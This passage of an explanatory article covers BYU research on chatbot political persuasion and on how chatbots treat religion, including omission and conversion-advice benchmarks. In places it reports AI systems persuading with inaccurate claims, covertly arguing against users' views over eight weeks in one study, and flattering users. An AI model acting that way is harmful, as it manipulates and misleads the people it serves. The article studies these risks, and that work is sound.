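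These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. Argyle and colleagues report that their design could reliably detect differences of about 2 points but might miss differences of 1 to 1.5 points. The result is therefore good evidence against the large advantages that campaign consultants sometimes hope for, but weak evidence against small ones, which could still matter in a close election.

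It also applies only to the versions of tailoring and active thought that the group tested. The researchers suggest that less accessible personal information might help more, or that tailoring might work through the bond between two people. A six-turn chat with a machine may also provoke less thought than repeated conversations would. But they argue that anyone who finds a better version should explain why it works when the common ones don't, since the current theories predict no such difference.

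### Larger studies and stronger models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Its results on tailoring agree with BYU's. Personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1, a real gain but too small for the BYU experiments to detect.

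The studies seem to disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. Chatting with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%. The BYU experiments should have detected an advantage of 3 points. But if the advantage is proportional to the size of the effect rather than fixed, it would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points (41–52% of BYU's typical 3-point effect), which the experiments could have missed.

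The number of facts presented may explain some of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim corresponded to a gain of about 0.3 points. A long chat can include more facts than a 200-word message. In the BYU experiments, one-sentence summaries of the arguments were similar across conditions, so the direct-persuasion chats may have added discussion without much new information.

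Static messages in the British study moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly twice the largest effect in the BYU experiments. The gap would probably be wider among comparable participants, since those at BYU mostly read arguments against their own views. In the British study, conversations moved the opinions of participants who initially disagreed with the model's position by an average of 15 points.

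The choice of issues probably matters here. The BYU researchers had picked two of the most divisive topics in American politics. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary by Argyle (2025), points out that attitudes to prominent or moralised issues tend to resist change, while views on less familiar policies are more flexible. Results from elections fit this explanation. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots moved Harris voters almost 4 points toward Trump and Trump voters 2.3 points toward Harris in 2024, compared with about 10 points for opposing voters in Canada and Poland.

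In the British study, persuasiveness also differed by 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training. The more persuasive version was less accurate. When its instructions called for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Argyle concluded that AI was a "very good, but likely not superhuman" persuader, and worried more about false information than about personalisation.

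Newer language models have compared better with human persuaders than earlier ones did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and found no overall difference between AI and people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 participants. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Stronger models may explain the change, but some of the chatbots' advantage could come from having people's attention for longer, since the video lasted no more than a minute and the typical chat ran to seven turns.

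These 20 points are not comparable with BYU's 2.5 to 4. Chen's team measured the share of people who supported the policy, whereas BYU measured movement along a scale. Someone who goes from neutral to mild support on a five-point scale has moved only a quarter of its length but counts as a new supporter in Chen's measure.

Chen and colleagues also found that asking a model for facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. Doing so helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Findings about how to persuade with one model, including BYU's results with GPT-4, may therefore not hold for another.

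### Paid participants and everyday use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were paid to take part. BYU's participants received $3 and had to finish their six-turn chats before they could continue the survey. Argyle and colleagues say that the effects might shrink amid the distractions of ordinary life, and that they don't know what longer or repeated exposure would do. In the British study, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

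Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion outside a survey. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. The effect may have been small partly because the policy seldom came up, but the same would be true of most people's conversations with chatbots.

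### Training people to disagree

By November 2025 the BYU group had moved from improving individual conversations to teaching people how to have them. Busby, Argyle, Davis, Gubler, Lyman and Wingate prepared a paper, *Productive Disagreement as a Skill*, for the 2026 meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association. The Social Science and AI Lab's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* describes the project, in which one AI agent coaches participants in handling political disagreement and another then plays an opponent, so they can practise without endangering a friendship.

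The coach is meant to teach people a skill they can use on their own, whereas the gun assistant supplied the words. The researchers also use the practice opponent to evaluate participants' progress. This could be misleading if the model gives way more easily than a person would, so it matters more whether the training carries over to conversations with people. The lab states in its summary that guided practice can build confidence and reduce conflict, but gives no sample or effect sizes.

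## Tests of chatbots on religion, and Wingate's public views on AI

In 2026 Wingate published research on what commercial chatbots tell people who ask for advice. He is the academic lead of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), which joins BYU with Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The idea came from the church that owns BYU. In *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Gerrit Gong (2025), one of its apostles, proposed a financially independent evaluation of how AI portrays religion. Gong introduced the consortium at a summit in Athens on 26 May 2026, where its researchers presented their first results, according to Church News (2026). CEFE-AI lists the Simmons Research Endowment and the B. H. Roberts Foundation as funders. The foundation's executive director, Josh Coates, co-wrote the consortium's two main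 studies. CEFE-AI wants AI to represent religions accurately, honestly and respectfully, and says it is not trying to convert anyone or embarrass AI companies.

### Counting mentions of religion

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) studied omissive bias, a model's failure to mention a relevant perspective. Most research on bias looks instead for hostile or stereotyped content in a model's answers. They built a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, from questions that don't mention religion but that many people would consider partly religious, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

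Most of the questions come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Software picked out about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 conversations. The researchers used a language model to cut these to about 4,500, then GPT-5 to cut them to about 1,100, and chose 205 by hand. They added 138 questions from religious sources, for a total of 343. For the final benchmark, they kept the 150 with the largest mismatch between what people expected and what models did. Of these, 109 come from WildChat, 26 from Latter-day Saint materials, and 15 from other religious sources.

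The researchers put each question once to 27 models, with no information about the user. One of the 27, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored the answers, a method called LLM-as-judge. An answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The mean score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

They also surveyed 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten of the 343 questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("maybe"). Religious participants gave higher ratings, but those from non-religious participants were still moderate.

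Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's ratings and the models' scores was 0.257, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the scores rise exactly in line with people's expectations. Expectations therefore account for about 7% of the variation in the models' scores (0.257 squared is 0.066). Wingate and colleagues call the two "largely uncorrelated", but with 343 questions, chance alone would very rarely produce a correlation this large. The models seem to respond a little to the same cues as people. The survey may also have lowered the correlation, since ratings clustered near "maybe" would leave little variation for the models to match.

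### How much the scores can show

The figure of 0.084 applies only to the questions chosen for the benchmark. It is not the rate at which chatbots mention religion in general, or even on the original 343 questions. If models mentioned religion half the time on 100 questions and 5% of the time on another 200, their overall rate would be 20%, but a benchmark made from 150 of the second group would give a score of 5%. Choosing questions by mismatch has a similar effect.

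The benchmark still allows comparisons between models, and Deseret News (2026) reported that Grok 4.20 and a Mistral model scored best. But a model could get a perfect score by mentioning religion in every answer, and the researchers say they want better-calibrated answers, not religion in all of them. The correlation is a closer measure of that aim because it depends on whether a model mentions religion in the right places.

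The survey asked about questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", but someone who expects a friend to mention prayer may not want a chatbot to do so. BYU announced that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions, which is a stronger claim than an average answer of "maybe" supports. The published percentages also depend on how the researchers counted "maybe", which they do not explain. If 30% of participants choose "maybe" and 30% choose something higher, the share who expect religion could be 30% or 60%.

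The paper contradicts itself about which topics models most often discuss without mentioning religion. According to its abstract and discussion, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death or truth than on practical ones about grief or marriage. Its results section reports nearly the reverse, with high scores for grief and happiness and low ones for ethics and the meaning of life. The rates given to the press fit the results section. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that models mentioned religion in 16% of answers about grief and 5% of answers about ethics, and Deseret News gives 3% for existential questions.

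The choice of questions might explain this. If models often mentioned religion on existential questions in the full set, those questions would have shown little mismatch and been dropped, leaving the ones on which models did not mention religion. Both statements could then be true because they would describe different sets of questions. Wingate has hypothesized that models omit religion because they treat it as abstract theology rather than practical help. His hypothesis depends on the abstract's version of the results.

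The judge's scores are also open to question. The researchers print two answers as examples of silence on religion. In one, a user who made a lot of mistakes in the past year asks what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested steps such as apologising, and ended with a list of people who could help in serious cases, including a "spiritual advisor". The judge's instructions allow credit for a passing mention in a list of options, so this answer arguably deserved full marks. One doubtful case isn't enough to show how common such errors are, but because so few answers were counted as mentioning religion, even rare errors matter. If 5% of the answers scored as zero contained a mention like this one, the true rate would be 13%, not 8.4%. The researchers leave further tests of the judge's reliability to future work.

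A mostly secular answer can also earn full marks. In an example from CEFE-AI's own slides, a long answer about happiness earned them for a reference to Buddhism. Wingate accepts that the benchmark measures whether religion appears, not how well the model discusses it.

The other printed example is "How old is the universe?" By the researchers' measure, 65% of people expected religion in the answer, and no model mentioned religion. GPT-5.4 replied that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the evidence. The researchers comment that this answer left out creation narratives and the views of young-earth creationists.

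Religion doesn't necessarily belong in an answer about the age of the universe, even though people may well be right that it comes up when friends discuss the subject. The user is asking for a number, which is the same whatever they believe, and putting young-earth creationism beside the measurements could suggest that the evidence is divided. The case for mentioning religion is much better when a user regrets past mistakes, since confession and repentance are things that person could do. Under the benchmark, leaving religion out is the same fault in both answers.

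### Advice on changing religion

CEFE-AI's other main test measures whether chatbots favour some religions over others. Wingate often discusses the study in interviews, though he is not an author. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell each of 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. They tested all 182 possible switches between 14 religions, counting atheism and agnosticism, and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

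For each model, J is the average encouragement to join a religion and L the average encouragement to leave it. The model's asymmetry is the mean difference between the two, ignoring the sign:

asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J − L|

R is the number of religions, and the sum runs over all of them. A model scores zero if it encourages every conversion equally or discourages every conversion equally.

The measure is relative, because each answer counts once toward joining one religion and once toward leaving another. If a model gave a neutral 4 to every conversion except those to the Jehovah's Witnesses, which got a 1, the Witnesses would have a J of 1 and an L of 4. Every other religion would have a J of 4 but an L of 3.77, because one of the 13 ways to leave it leads to the Witnesses. The asymmetry would be (3 + 13 × 0.23) / 14, or about 0.43. The other 13 religions would look slightly favoured, although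 the model never encouraged anyone to join them.

On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage joining were 67% lower for the Witnesses than for Catholicism. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven model. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversions in general, while the others tended to encourage them. Buddhism came out as balanced on average because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

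This judge has been better validated than the one in the omission study. Six people rated a sample of 28 answers, and in 88% of comparisons the person's rating was within one point of GPT-5.4's. Rewording the user's message did not change the overall pattern. The position of individual religions may be less stable, since Wingate told Deseret News that Latter-day Saints were among the disfavoured groups in earlier versions of the test, whereas in the final version they were near the middle.

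Israelsen and colleagues decline to describe the asymmetry as bias. Some religions do not accept new members, and some demand more of converts than others do, so a model might have reason to be more cautious about one conversion than another. Wingate does call it bias. In an interview with DZ Kalman, host of the podcast *Belief in the Future*, published by Sinai and Synapses, he said that a model could defensibly be cautious about all conversions or supportive of all of them, but not cautious about some and supportive of others. He argued that anyone could list grievances against any religion, and that small differences could do real harm when multiplied over hundreds of millions of conversations a day.

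His position is hard to reconcile with another of his principles, that AI should be honest about controversy. If leaving one group is harder on people than leaving another, an honest adviser would give unequal warnings. Equal treatment would then have to mean applying the same standard of evidence to each religion, which the asymmetry score can't measure.

Wingate suspects that the Witnesses' low score comes from hostile comments online. He told Kalman that developers worked to remove antisemitism and Islamophobia after researchers found them in early models, but that probably nobody checked for bias against the Witnesses. Israelsen and colleagues think that later training also contributes, because they found larger differences between the models than they would expect from the raw text alone.

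### What Wingate wants from developers

Wingate argues that leaving religion out does not make a chatbot neutral. He considers secular rationalism a principled stance, but still a stance. He thinks a model can lean that way and still acknowledge that religion matters to the person using it. He worries about the "gentle erasure" of religion from online discussion as more people turn to AI for advice. He told Deseret News that if Google never returned a result for Coke, the drink would fade from public consciousness. CEFE-AI has so far measured only what chatbots write, not whether it affects people in the way he predicts.

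He also wants developers to state a policy on religion. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the companies want their models to behave, barely mention religion. Wingate concludes that the models' silence on the subject is probably an accident of training. He said he could accept a policy he disagreed with, as long as someone had thought it through and written it down. He recognises that companies may avoid the subject for fear of seeming to proselytise.

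The way his team built the benchmark suggests that models can recognise where religion is relevant. The team told GPT-5 to keep only questions to which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality, and it found about 1,100. So the models' silence about religion may reflect a default style of giving advice more than an inability to see the connection. If so, a developer could change it fairly easily.

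Wingate calls a broadly pluralistic approach "the only possible way" for AI to handle religion, because believers disagree even within one faith. He had expected his colleagues to give him the Baptist or the Catholic answer to a question, but they told him there were several. He also imagined a parent who wants a child to hear only the faithful Latter-day Saint answer about what happens after death, and said that Jewish and atheist families might likewise want only their own views taught. Presenting many views and giving each family its own are two different kinds of pluralistic alignment, and he left open how to balance them.

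At a webinar with Wingate in July 2026, Michael Graham of the Keller Center, an evangelical research group, criticised chatbot answers that cover several traditions. Wadsworth (2026) reports in *AI and Benchmarks* that Graham said giving each tradition 75 to 125 words creates an illusion of religious literacy. He would prefer chatbots to spend most of the answer on the tradition the user asked about, then offer other perspectives.

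Wingate's most practical argument for having chatbots mention religion is that it can lead users to seek out other people. He would like a chatbot to tell a grieving user to talk to a person, and a congregation is one place to find someone. He told Kalman that this was about human connection and "not even about values or religion." The argument is a good reason to suggest a rabbi or a pastor to someone in distress, but not to bring up religion when someone asks how old the universe is.

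He has also proposed a seal of approval for models that handle religious and ethical questions well. Religious leaders, psychologists, philosophers and ethicists would help set the standard. CEFE-AI has not yet taken its results to the AI companies because the papers are still preprints. Wingate said the group had talked to Anthropic and given feedback on Claude's constitution, but he had no idea whether it would have any effect.

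### Kalman's objections

Kalman thinks AI needs to be able to discuss faith well, but he had several doubts about the project. In his introduction to the interview, he said that CEFE-AI treats religion as a special interest seeking better treatment, whereas he read Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI as speaking for humanity as a whole. He did not raise this criticism with Wingate directly. Wingate's argument about human connection partly answers it, since loneliness is not a religious concern. But Wingate also guessed that AI companies hear similar requests from Portugal, Coca-Cola and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, which is close to Kalman's point.

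Kalman also doubted that faiths are similar enough to compare. Judaism is an ethnicity as well as a religion, so treating it fairly involves dealing with antisemitic conspiracy theories and Zionism. Many Americans regard Scientology as a cult and would object to equal treatment for it. Wingate replied that CEFE-AI has modest aims and that some of these problems are beyond it. He would have a model describe each group as its members see it while acknowledging the controversy. This is a workable rule for describing a religion, but it doesn't settle how much a model should encourage someone who wants to join.

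The tests also leave out the information a chatbot has about its user, and Kalman pointed out that someone who asks Claude for advice may already have told it a great deal. Wingate called this "a very severe limitation" and said the team accepted it to make the tests reproducible. The next phase will add information about the user. The main question may then be whether a Jewish answer, for example, is a good one, rather than whether the model left something out.

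In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) gave eight AI systems 140 moral dilemmas and scored the advice by Islamic standards, from −1 for harmful to +1 for excellent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 when the user did not mention a religion, 0.73 when the user said they were a practising Muslim, and 0.87 with a one-page guide to giving good advice. Stating the user's faith raised the scores of seven systems much more than that of the eighth, an assistant already designed for Muslims. Kadous and Olsen treat the gap between scores with and without this information as the tendency that Wingate and colleagues call omissive bias. If they are right, the bias is smallest for users who tell the chatbot what they believe, and a test that leaves out this information will overstate the bias those users encounter.

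### Dependence, misuse and optimism

Wingate's concern about isolation extends beyond religion. In *Love Artificially* (Atwood, 2026), he said that a relationship with a chatbot is not a problem in itself, but "it crosses a line when it's displacing real human relationships". Chatbots never lose their temper and tend to tell people what they want to hear. He told Kalman that religion, by contrast, asks people to change and make sacrifices, so a flattering chatbot would be a poor substitute for a pastor. He also warns of overreliance, such as when students can no longer write without AI. Still, he thinks an AI companion is probably better than no companion for a lonely person in a nursing home. He also thinks people can use AI to rehearse difficult conversations, and he is planning a project on political disagreement based on that idea.

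Wingate has said little about AI escaping human control. In the spring of 2023, when chatbots were far less capable than they are now, *I, Chatbot* (Atwood, 2023) reported that he was not worried about "sci-fi robot overlords". He was more concerned about what naive, unscrupulous or profit-driven people would do with the technology. In his 2026 interviews with Kalman and Deseret News, he talked about bias, dependence and isolation.

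By then he was calling himself a techno-optimist. "I trust the goodness of people," he said in Y Magazine's *Facing AI with Faith* (2026), while recognising that AI has dangers. But at the July webinar he said that hoping AI will do the right thing is not enough, and that people have to design it to do so.

Wingate mostly asks AI technical questions and never asks it for advice about life. While preparing the omission study, he used his personal account to test a question about having an affair with a co-worker, posing it first as a Latter-day Saint and then as a Buddhist. Afterwards he felt he should explain the chat history to his wife. He told Kalman that avoiding AI for such questions may be "a bit of a luxury belief", since he has a family and a religious community to turn to. He found it painful to read the WildChat questions about how to find happiness, because some of the people asking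 may have had nobody else to ask.
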